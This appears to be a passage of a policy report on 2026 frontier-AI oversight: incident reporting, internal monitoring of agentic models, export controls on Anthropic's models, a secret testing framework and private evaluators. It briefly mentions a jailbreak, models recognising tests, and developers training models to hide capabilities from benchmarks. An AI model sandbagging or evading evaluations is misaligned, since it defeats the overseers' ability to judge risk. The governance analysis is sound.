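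A reporting duty works only if companies look for incidents. UK AISI has strong security staff and still needed up to three days to notice its own. Heavy penalties for every reported incident could make companies monitor less, so a law would do better to punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. UK AISI warns that past incidents can't reveal every new kind of failure, and it calls how to find new kinds an urgent, open technical question.

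Checks on internal use would most directly address what happened in July. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. It also began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and staff could interrupt dangerous activity. A version of Astra had to pass tests of whether it behaved as intended, and go through a period of restricted use, before most employees could use it as a coding agent. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI accepts that a model this capable needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

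OpenAI wrote these rules and decides whether it has followed them. A public tester could check the monitoring by staging a harmless violation and seeing whether anyone responds. UK AISI has already run voluntary stress tests of frontier companies' internal monitors. A law could require such a check before a company gives a highly capable model access to the internet or to its own code, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

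### Is a fast, imperfect test better than none?

In four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI produced a clear warning using about $2,000 worth of tokens, though building the test cost much more. The warning was useful even though the model was already on sale. The NCSC told British organisations to treat any assessment of hacking risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, it also advised them to fix weaknesses within hours and take old systems offline if they couldn't monitor or repair them. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects models with published weights to reach this level during 2027, so defenders have perhaps a year to prepare.

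Haigh also warned against reading too much into the result. The simulated company had automated protection but no security team, and it was smaller and simpler than most real networks. The test doesn't show that the model could avoid detection by competent defenders.

Officials usually learn more from a quick test when it finds a danger than when it doesn't. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 percent of new models have some grave danger, and that a short test catches half of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. A flag would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 34 percent, which is plenty of reason to investigate further. A pass would lower it only to 2.7 percent.

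The strongest reason not to run such a test is that people may treat a pass as proof of safety. A company could advertise the pass, and officials could relax more useful checks, which might make a weak test worse than none. The testing office can reduce this risk by publishing what it didn't test, how long it had and whether the model seemed to recognise the tests. Apollo's explanation of why its low rates proved little is a good example.

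In a 30-day review, testers should run the existing tests in the first few days and compare the results with the previous model's. They can then spend the rest of the time on whatever has changed most. Slow studies can continue after the deadline, but they will help only if the government can still act on what they find.

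## Does fast official discretion protect the public or invite abuse?

The US government can act very quickly on a warning about an AI model. On 12 June 2026 it gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an order that led the company to switch off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every customer worldwide. The ninety-minute figure comes from *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit in which the nonprofit Protect Democracy asks a court to make the government release its rules on AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI withheld its GPT-5.6 models from the general public at officials' request.

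No statute specified how these officials should review a model or when they should stop one. They used discretion, the freedom to decide a case on their own judgement. Abundance writers generally want capable officials to have more of it.

### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out hacking tasks before releasing it to the public. Anyone who got around the block with a jailbreak might be able to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the warning came from a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to officials. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also sells its own models.

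Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. His order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it cut off everybody.

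Lutnick signed the letter, but other people may have had more say. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the first response, none of them from CAISI.

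On Monday 15 June, technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department. Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to help the company reopen access. On 26 June Lutnick let the "trusted partners" on a list use Mythos 5 again, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Protect Democracy says the public still doesn't know who was on the list or how officials chose them. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. The word "now" implies something had changed, but he didn't say what.

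OpenAI also announced its limited release on 26 June. It had shown officials what its new models could do, and at their request it gave the models first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mayer Brown article on Mondaq, quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. DW also reports the government's request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. It is unclear which official cleared the wider release.

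| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for access by any foreign national | Asked OpenAI to start with vetted partners |
| Stage | After release | Before general release |
| Dates | 12 to 30 June (18 days) | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) |
| Legal authority | Export-control law | A request, with no public legal order |
| CAISI's part | Tests with little apparent influence | Peripheral |
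| CAISI's evidence | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### A borrowed power

Lutnick's letter relied on two parts of export-control law. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that fear.

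But the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. A provision about hostile intelligence services is also an odd basis for restricting every foreigner, including, for example, a bookkeeper in Canada.

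Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, has sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. A court may never rule on this, because judges usually dismiss disputes over orders that are no longer in force. The export-control statute also exempts most decisions under it from the usual federal requirements for public notice and judicial review.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that fast discretionary decisions can become policy, as each sets a precedent for the next until officials have something like a rule that nobody outside government has debated. He accepts that governing a new technology often starts this way, because events move faster than rulemaking.

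### Was this state capacity or only speed?

Whether the order succeeded depends on its purpose, which Lutnick didn't state in his letter. The accounts Hoefer collected within days of the order disagree. Most describe the order as a response to the jailbreak. One security researcher who saw the underlying work said it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. According to another report, based on a single source, officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

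If officials wanted to close a jailbreak, they may have succeeded. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. The order lasted 18 days, less than the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act. But Anthropic says that other models already on sale could do the same things. If that is true, the order temporarily removed only one source of the danger. If officials were worried about a Chinese group that already had access, they could have prevented further copying but not reversed whatever the group had already done.

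The decision showed more speed than state capacity. The officials had plenty of freedom to act, but their legal authority was doubtful. CAISI had relevant information, but the decision-makers seem to have used little of it. They also had no practical way to restrict foreign users without cutting off Americans, some of whom were using the models to defend computer networks.

The government handled GPT-5.6 more gently and probably better. Partners could use the models during the delay, and no customer lost a product they already relied on. But OpenAI had just watched the same government take a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to doubt that complying with the request was voluntary.

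### Rules that only some companies have read

The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June could have made such decisions more predictable. The White House finished it by 1 August but decided not to publish it. Trump's order classifies only the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but a White House official told Axios that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" unclassified things "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

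A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to hide its abilities, which is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. That reason doesn't apply to most of what the framework is supposed to contain, such as how officials will protect a company's secrets, what they will do about leaks by insiders, and who can become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether even allied governments could qualify.

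Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and on 4 August officials went through it at a meeting with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reports that some smaller companies also attended, but Stan (2026), citing Semafor in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that commented on the draft can plan its next release around the rules, which gives it an advantage over a start-up that wasn't invited and can't tell how to prepare a model for government testing.

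More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It had not done so by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. The government then reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the documents, but in October it declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information.

Protect Democracy argues that secrecy stops the ordinary checks on officials from working. Congress can't oversee a programme it hasn't seen, courts can't review a decision they can't identify, and a company that officials leave out can't find out why. Its complaint also raises the possibility of favouritism. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), its web page for the case, adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

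These are a litigant's claims, and the summer's events don't prove them. Anthropic was treated more harshly than OpenAI while in a dispute with the administration, which had already removed a former Anthropic researcher from CAISI. That is consistent with retaliation, but ordinary caution could also explain the difference, because Anthropic's models were already on sale with a reported flaw and OpenAI's weren't. Senior officials also pressed for Anthropic's models to return, which would be odd if the aim were simply to punish the company. Secrecy makes favouritism hard to prove and leaves honest officials unable to disprove it.

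The lack of public information about the government's framework also hinders safety research. OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face about six weeks later. Protect Democracy points out that people now working to prevent a repeat can't know whether the framework tests for that kind of attack.

In June, officials also told CAISI, the government's own AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 26 June, a Republican senator wrote to two White House officials about the pause (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The same day, Lutnick declared the safeguards on Mythos 5 appropriate for trusted partners. A CAISI report could have helped outsiders judge whether he was right.

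### The NSA sets the test and marks it

Even an agency that shows no favouritism can build a bad test. Under Trump's order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered model and, on the natural reading, decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this process has no outside experts to catch mistakes. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model would fall below the threshold, and outsiders would have no way of noticing. By comparison, the public knows about the configuration error in Britain's Zero Energy test because UK AISI admitted it.

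Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the standards. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

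The assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. Because the NSA is part of that department, an assessor might hesitate to tell the department that the NSA's benchmark was poor. Reporting to Congress as well would help. An extra assessor also takes time, but it needn't delay reviews, since it could examine the benchmark before any model arrived and recheck it periodically.

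The double role matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because a wrong decision only changes which models the government asks to see. It would matter much more under the American AI Security Act, which would let the NSA impose conditions on a release. A company that thought the agency had misread a test would then be appealing to the people who wrote the test.

### Why binding rules need notice and reasons

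Like most writers who want a more capable state, OpenAI wants "adaptive" institutions that can update their standards as AI changes. In her markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan responds that an adaptive body also has discretion. If it can revise its standards at any time, the most technically capable company it deals with can always try to influence the next revision.

Khan distinguishes voluntary standards, which a body can revise freely, from binding requirements. For binding requirements, the Administrative Procedure Act generally makes a federal agency give notice, take public comment and explain its decisions. Khan thinks these steps protect both the public and companies, because open consultation makes it harder for one company to shape a rule in private, and companies can plan around a rule that officials can't change overnight.

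Abundance advocates reply that an average rule takes four years, which is far too long given Pahlka's estimate of how fast AI changes. Public notice can also be dangerous, because an agency that invited comments on how to respond to an unfixed jailbreak would alert attackers to it.

Interest groups can also capture formal procedures. As Bagley and Schleicher argue, opportunities to participate favour small, well-organised groups. In a public consultation, the companies that saw the White House framework would probably still have written the longest and best-informed comments, because they have the staff. Consultation may not have removed that advantage, but the comments would have been public, and an academic or a smaller competitor could have answered them.

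Khan's objection also covers only changes to binding rules, not every decision made under them. An agency could spend a year consulting on when it may suspend a model and then apply the rule in an afternoon. American law already lets agencies skip notice and comment when they have good cause, such as an emergency, so the four-year average isn't a legal minimum.

### Can the public judge officials by results?

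Many abundance writers would rather hold officials accountable for results than for following procedure. This works well for a broadband programme, because anyone can count the homes it has connected. It works less well for an office that guards against catastrophe, because catastrophes are usually absent anyway, so their absence is weak evidence that the office is effective.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each new frontier model would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody reviewed it. An excellent office prevents every catastrophe, and a useless one prevents none. After *n* models without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the excellent office by a ratio of

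1 / 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

With twelve models a year, the ratio after one year without a catastrophe is 1.13 to 1. Someone who started out undecided should then be 53 percent confident that the office is excellent. Reaching 95 percent would take 293 models without a catastrophe, or about 24 years. If the office were useless, the first catastrophe would come after about eight years on average. Anyone who judged the office by catastrophes alone would therefore probably find out too late that it was useless.

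People can sometimes see what an official prevented. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to clear the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Thousands of babies were born with severe malformations in countries that had allowed the drug, so Americans could see what she had spared them. AI is unlikely to offer such a clean comparison, because companies sell frontier models in many countries at once, and a cyberattack or a virus can spread from a country that allowed a model to one that didn't.

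The case for accountability by results is stronger when officials answer for smaller results that do occur. In June, they could have recorded what they expected the jailbreak to let an attacker do, how likely they thought it was that other models had the same weakness, and how long a fix would take. CAISI could have checked each prediction within weeks. Over several years, the record would show whether the officials had good judgement, even if no catastrophe ever happened. But they would have to write the predictions down before they knew the answers, and an outsider would have to be able to read them. This is also procedure, but much lighter than an impact statement.

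### Ways to act fast and answer for it later

Anthropic published safeguards against overreach on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. They would protect the company from its regulator, so it has an obvious interest in them, but they would also address most of the critics' complaints.

One option is to limit the grounds for action. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act only on the four violations it lists, never on the agency's own assessment of the danger. Officials would find it harder to pick on a company they disliked. But in June the warning came from another company after the model was on sale. Under the framework, even if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, they couldn't have acted until the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation had found a significant risk.

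Congress could fill the gap by also letting officials act when government testers have reproduced a specific dangerous capability in a model. The decision would then depend on CAISI's findings, which officials were free to ignore in June. This requirement probably wouldn't have delayed the June order much, since CAISI seems to have already tested the model.

Anthropic would normally make the agency go to court for a remedy. For an imminent catastrophic risk, it suggests either a faster lawsuit or provisional remedies that officials must reverse after a set period unless a court upholds them. It doesn't say how long the period should be. One model is the federal temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours without hearing the other side. It normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for good cause.

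A 14-day limit on the June order would have run out on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls. To keep Fable 5 off the market for the remaining four days, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence.

A time limit also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. The table reuses the illustrative figures from the earlier calculation about extending a review, $20 million for each day of delay and $1 trillion for a catastrophe. It assumes the order would certainly prevent the catastrophe.

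| Length of the order | Cost of delay | Chance of catastrophe needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $280 million | 0.028% (about 1 in 3,600) |
| 90 days | $1.8 billion | 0.18% (about 1 in 560) |
| One year | $7.3 billion | 0.73% (about 1 in 140) |

On these figures, a credible phone call from a rival company might justify a two-week order, but a year-long order would require much better evidence. Officials could get around the time limit by issuing one 14-day order after another, so a law should forbid them from renewing an order on the same evidence. A provisional order would come too late for a model whose weights have already been published.

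Whether the agency or the developer has to go to court matters a good deal. A developer that can appeal may choose not to, because the same officials will handle its next model. A customer brought the lawsuit over the June order that Mondaq describes. If the agency has to defend its order before a judge, the court will examine the order even when the developer would rather not challenge it. Anthropic would also give developers an expedited appeal, which is a useful addition to that review but a poor substitute for it. Judges can read classified evidence in private, and they could ask experts at the research centres Liu names to explain it.

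Published reasons would let other people compare cases. Anthropic wants an agency to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard, and nobody outside the agency can check that without knowing why it acted. In June, a single page could have stated the legal ground, the kind of danger, whether CAISI had confirmed it, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The government could have kept the details of the jailbreak secret until the company had fixed it, while giving the full evidence to the court and the relevant committees of Congress immediately. When Anthropic switched the models off, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Anthropic).

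A later audit could examine what officials had no time to check. The auditor would retest the jailbreak on the original Fable 5, on the repaired version and on competitors' models from the same month. It would also look at who had contacted the officials and whether those people stood to gain. The GAO could do the audit if it borrowed technical staff. If the audit found that the danger had been exaggerated, the officials wouldn't necessarily deserve blame, because a good decision made on weak evidence often turns out to have been unnecessary. They would deserve blame if they had ignored CAISI's results or treated two similar models differently for no good reason.

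The companies have already accepted similar checks on themselves. Besides hiring external auditors to monitor the safety of their models under the White House's voluntary accord, they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA. Nobody has a similar job checking the officials who decide whether the models can stay on sale.

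## Should capacity come before binding rules, and can private evaluators fill the gap?

Congress could build up CAISI before requiring outside evaluation of AI models, impose the requirement now and build capacity afterward, or expand both together. OpenAI wants capacity first, while Anthropic wants rules first. The choice is easier if Congress considers how much capacity each duty requires. A company can publish a safety plan before the government has staff to review it, but the government needs testers before it can run compulsory tests. Private evaluators could do much of the testing, but officials would still need enough expertise to license them and catch bad work.

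### Capacity first, rules first or both in step

OpenAI proposes making CAISI's evaluation compulsory once CAISI has enough expertise. It wants CAISI to take on new responsibilities gradually, each with the staff, equipment, money and legal powers to carry it out. The best argument for this order is that an unready office may delay releases for no benefit or approve models it hasn't properly examined, and a few embarrassing mistakes could discredit public testing for years.

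Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI test models, write standards, certify private assessors and work out how to measure AI systems that improve themselves. The science behind each job is immature, and all four jobs need the same scarce experts. She thinks new agencies often disappoint because they start several such jobs at once.

OpenAI lists published safety frameworks, incident reports and annual outside audits as minimum requirements for a federal law. These wouldn't depend on CAISI's readiness, but the main duty would, so Congress could still delay it indefinitely by underfunding CAISI.

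Anthropic's proposal would require each covered developer to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic admits that no mature group of evaluators exists yet, so developers would also have to test their own models. The case for moving early is that companies will keep releasing models while the government hires, and evaluators have little reason to expand until someone is required to pay for their work. The government would also need fewer testers, because its agency would mainly check whether developers and evaluators had done their jobs.

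Six months is a short time, though, because federal agencies often take six to nine months to fill one critical technical job. Evaluators could therefore start work before the agency had hired anyone able to judge whether they were qualified.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes developing public and private capacity in stages. The government would do the independent checking at first, because no private market for it exists. It would then gradually hand the work to approved private firms if they prove good enough, and keep the power to act when they fail.

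A law could also tie each duty to a mark that the testing office has to reach. The marks below are only an illustration.

| Mark | Duty that begins |
|---|---|
| The law takes effect | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| The agency has licensed at least three evaluators | Developers undergo outside evaluation every six months |
| The agency has finished nine out of ten voluntary reviews on time for a year | The most capable models need a public evaluation before release |
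| Two years have passed | Any duty that hasn't begun begins anyway |

The marks should measure finished work, because an agency can reach a staffing target by hiring the wrong people. The two-year limit stops Congress from suspending the law by underfunding the agency. If the agency couldn't test models after two years, a licensed evaluator could do the pre-release test instead.

This order keeps most of the benefits of the other two. Its main weakness is that AI may advance faster than the marks allow, so the agency would need emergency powers from the start.

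### What if Congress overrides state laws too early?

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. Technology companies want Congress to override, or "preempt", such laws so that they can follow one set of rules. Khan warns that Congress can override a state law in a day but may need years to build its replacement. California's SB 53 is in force, with its own definitions and penalties. If Congress overrode it before CAISI had standards and working tests, developers would be subject to neither the state rules nor a functioning federal system.

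The draft Great American AI Act carried this risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Representative Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If a three-year federal override had begun in January 2027 and covered that requirement, it would have displaced the audits for 2028 and 2029. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

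Companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules. At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said states could define AI products differently and small businesses would find the differences hardest to manage. His group estimates the federal savings from a single standard at about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI. The cost to small businesses is a weaker argument against frontier safety laws, because few small businesses train frontier models.

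Anthropic says Congress should override state law only if the federal system is at least as strong as the measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions the federal government takes over. ARI sets similar conditions, partly in the same words, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent views. Neither condition quite solves Khan's timing problem, because Congress can pass a strong law before anybody can enforce it. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one was working. Illinois's audits, for example, would stop only after the first federal audits had finished.

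### Do binding duties create capacity?

The EU AI Office is the best example of a law creating an institution for frontier AI. It had about two years to recruit testers before it could enforce the AI Act. The Act clearly produced an office with legal powers and a reason to hire, but there is much less public evidence that it produced strong testers.

Britain built capacity first. UK AISI became the most accomplished public tester without a law requiring companies to cooperate. A government can therefore build testing skill without binding duties if it provides enough money and political support.

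A legal duty can achieve very little if the agency responsible lacks skilled staff. In 2023 California ordered its technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, describes how the department polled agencies through two emails and then reported that they used no such systems. Yet the state's unemployment programme was using an algorithm to score how likely applications were to be fraudulent, and its health insurance exchange was processing eligibility documents automatically, so the legislature learned almost nothing from a report that met the legal requirement.

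The EPA's late chemical reviews show that a stricter duty doesn't by itself give an agency enough staff. The FDA completed reviews faster when Congress combined deadlines with fees that paid for more reviewers. Duties seem to build capacity when they come with funding.

AI developers could afford such fees. In the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that took over the safety part of the Great American AI Act, the top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. If five such companies split the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI, each would pay $16.8 million a year, or about half a percent of the $3.3 billion average annual spending that the threshold implies. Congress should fix the fee in law, so that a company can't cut its payment after a bad review.

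Duties can also create demand for private evaluators, but demand won't immediately produce experts. Khan says a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI doesn't meaningfully exist today. OpenAI wants CAISI to give grants to new assessment organisations, and Khan replies that this work takes years, so it should come early in any timetable. The government needs to choose the recipients carefully, because its grants would shape which methods and organisations grow.

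### Who could stand in for public testers?

An outside auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, or whether the plan is good enough. A company could pass a compliance audit by following a weak plan. To judge the plan itself, the auditor has to understand the model, the danger and the safeguards, which is much closer to what CAISI and UK AISI do.

Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI's director would have licensed and overseen private auditors called "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, wouldn't have had to follow the auditor's recommendations.

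The FRONTIER Act goes further for the biggest companies. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator amuse's newsletter, describes its tiers. Large developers would be audited annually on whether they followed their published plans. Very large developers, which must also have more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan itself kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That judgement would also cover models used only inside the company.

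Illinois's SB 315 requires annual compliance audits, a provision that has been hard to get into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from their bill after fierce opposition, and that California's added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. Illinois kept its requirement, although Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

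California's AB 1405 and SB 813 address who is fit to audit AI. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that new California laws, signed in October, create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation doesn't oblige developers to hire an outside auditor, and under SB 53 they only have to disclose whether they used one.

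In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE check the NSA's standards. She thinks the extra cost would be manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. They would also be a good choice for classified tests, though they depend on the department for money.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see things that a review of the finished product misses, such as how staff use a model before release and whether anyone responds to monitoring alerts. They could also become friendly with the people they are supposed to check.

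The right to publish matters as much as access, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June report. Anthropic's framework would protect confidential information but otherwise generally let evaluators publish their concerns. Both companies could add that right to their agreements with embedded evaluators now.

| Substitute | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What it can see | What follows a bad finding |
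|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed organisation, Great American AI Act draft | The developer, as the client | The developer, from a licensed list | What it needs to audit the developer's models | The developer may reject the recommendations |
| Annual audit, Illinois SB 315 | The developer, as the client | The developer | Evidence of whether the developer followed its safeguards | The audit documents the breach |
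| Validated auditor, California | The developer, if it hires one | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract and other laws |
| Federally funded research centre | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | Classified standards, and possibly models | Federal agencies decide |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the agreement | The company, since the scheme is voluntary | Potentially training, internal use and monitoring | The company decides |

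Khan asks why Congress would build a private assessment industry for roughly five frontier developers. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to examine. With so few AI developers, she argues, government assessors might be quicker to set up, be more independent and have better access to classified information. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may make sense if new model versions and internal uses multiply the work.

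Her argument is strong on independence from companies. But evaluators also need independence from the administration, which stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. A private evaluator with a legal right to publish could have released its findings anyway. Using both public and private evaluators would make it harder for either a company or the White House to suppress a bad result.

### Evaluator shopping

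A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, a practice called evaluator shopping. Suppose a model deserves a bad report and each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of being too generous. A developer assigned one evaluator at random has a 20 percent chance of an undeserved good report. If it can privately sound out *k* evaluators and hire the most generous, its chance is 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 49 percent with three evaluators and 67 percent with five.

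An evaluator may also soften its findings to keep a client, even if the developer never shops around. The temptation would be unusually strong in frontier AI because it has so few developers. If three evaluators served five developers, at least one evaluator would have a single client and could lose all of its frontier work by offending that client.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is examining. It cites Enron as a warning. The energy company collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it.

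Pooled funding removes the direct payment, but a developer can still choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic therefore also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. In September the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to audits.

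Pollution auditing provides good evidence that these remedies work together. Economists including Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

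The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved. AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution readings. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate. If only two of ten evaluators can run a serious biological test, a lottery among all ten will usually pick one that can't. The agency should therefore choose at random from the evaluators qualified to test for the particular danger, excluding any with a conflict of interest.

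Companies may also resist having evaluators assigned to them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to some financial products, because banks could shop for good ratings before the financial crisis. The final law called for a study first, and the assignment system never started. A voluntary fund for AI evaluations would also be fragile, since a developer could stop paying after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

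### What the state would still have to do

To license an evaluator, officials have to decide what a competent test looks like, and nobody has settled that for loss of control or self-improving AI. Khan warns that whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI will need companies' help with the methods, but she wants public officials to have the final say, with published methods and independent checks.

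Officials would also need to see what evaluators and developers leave out. Companies may redact reports to protect trade secrets or security. Khan suggests they file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check whether the public version was complete. The government would need staff who could understand that copy and keep it secure.

The government should repeat some evaluations itself. If five developers each had two evaluations a year, officials could repeat two of the ten. If they chose at random, an evaluator that had done four of the ten carelessly would have about a 67 percent chance of having at least one of those four repeated. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it could probably handle two a year. But it would need the same access to models and the same skill as the evaluators it was checking.

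Similarly, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) recommended more federal support for independent auditors. It also recommended that the government learn to evaluate AI itself, as a backstop, and noted the concern that companies can capture the auditors they hire.

Aviation shows the danger of delegating without enough checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee found that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate. Outside AI evaluators would be more independent than a manufacturer's own staff, but an agency that couldn't assess their work would be in much the same position as the FAA.

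Private evaluators therefore reduce the number of testers a government needs more than they reduce the skill those testers need. They also give officials new work, such as investigating conflicts of interest, settling disputes over access and ensuring that evaluators protect the models they receive. A small evaluator holding a model with its safeguards removed would be an attractive target for spies. Anthropic would require evaluators with such access to have security in proportion to the possible damage.

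The agency must also watch for shortages of evaluators. The newsletter on the FRONTIER Act points out that a licence that only three firms can supply, after a nine-month wait, could keep new developers out as effectively as a ban. The bill would have the GAO review the evaluator market's capacity, independence and barriers to entry each year. If there were too few evaluators, the agency could fund new ones or do more of the work itself.

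### Where the measures stand in December 2026

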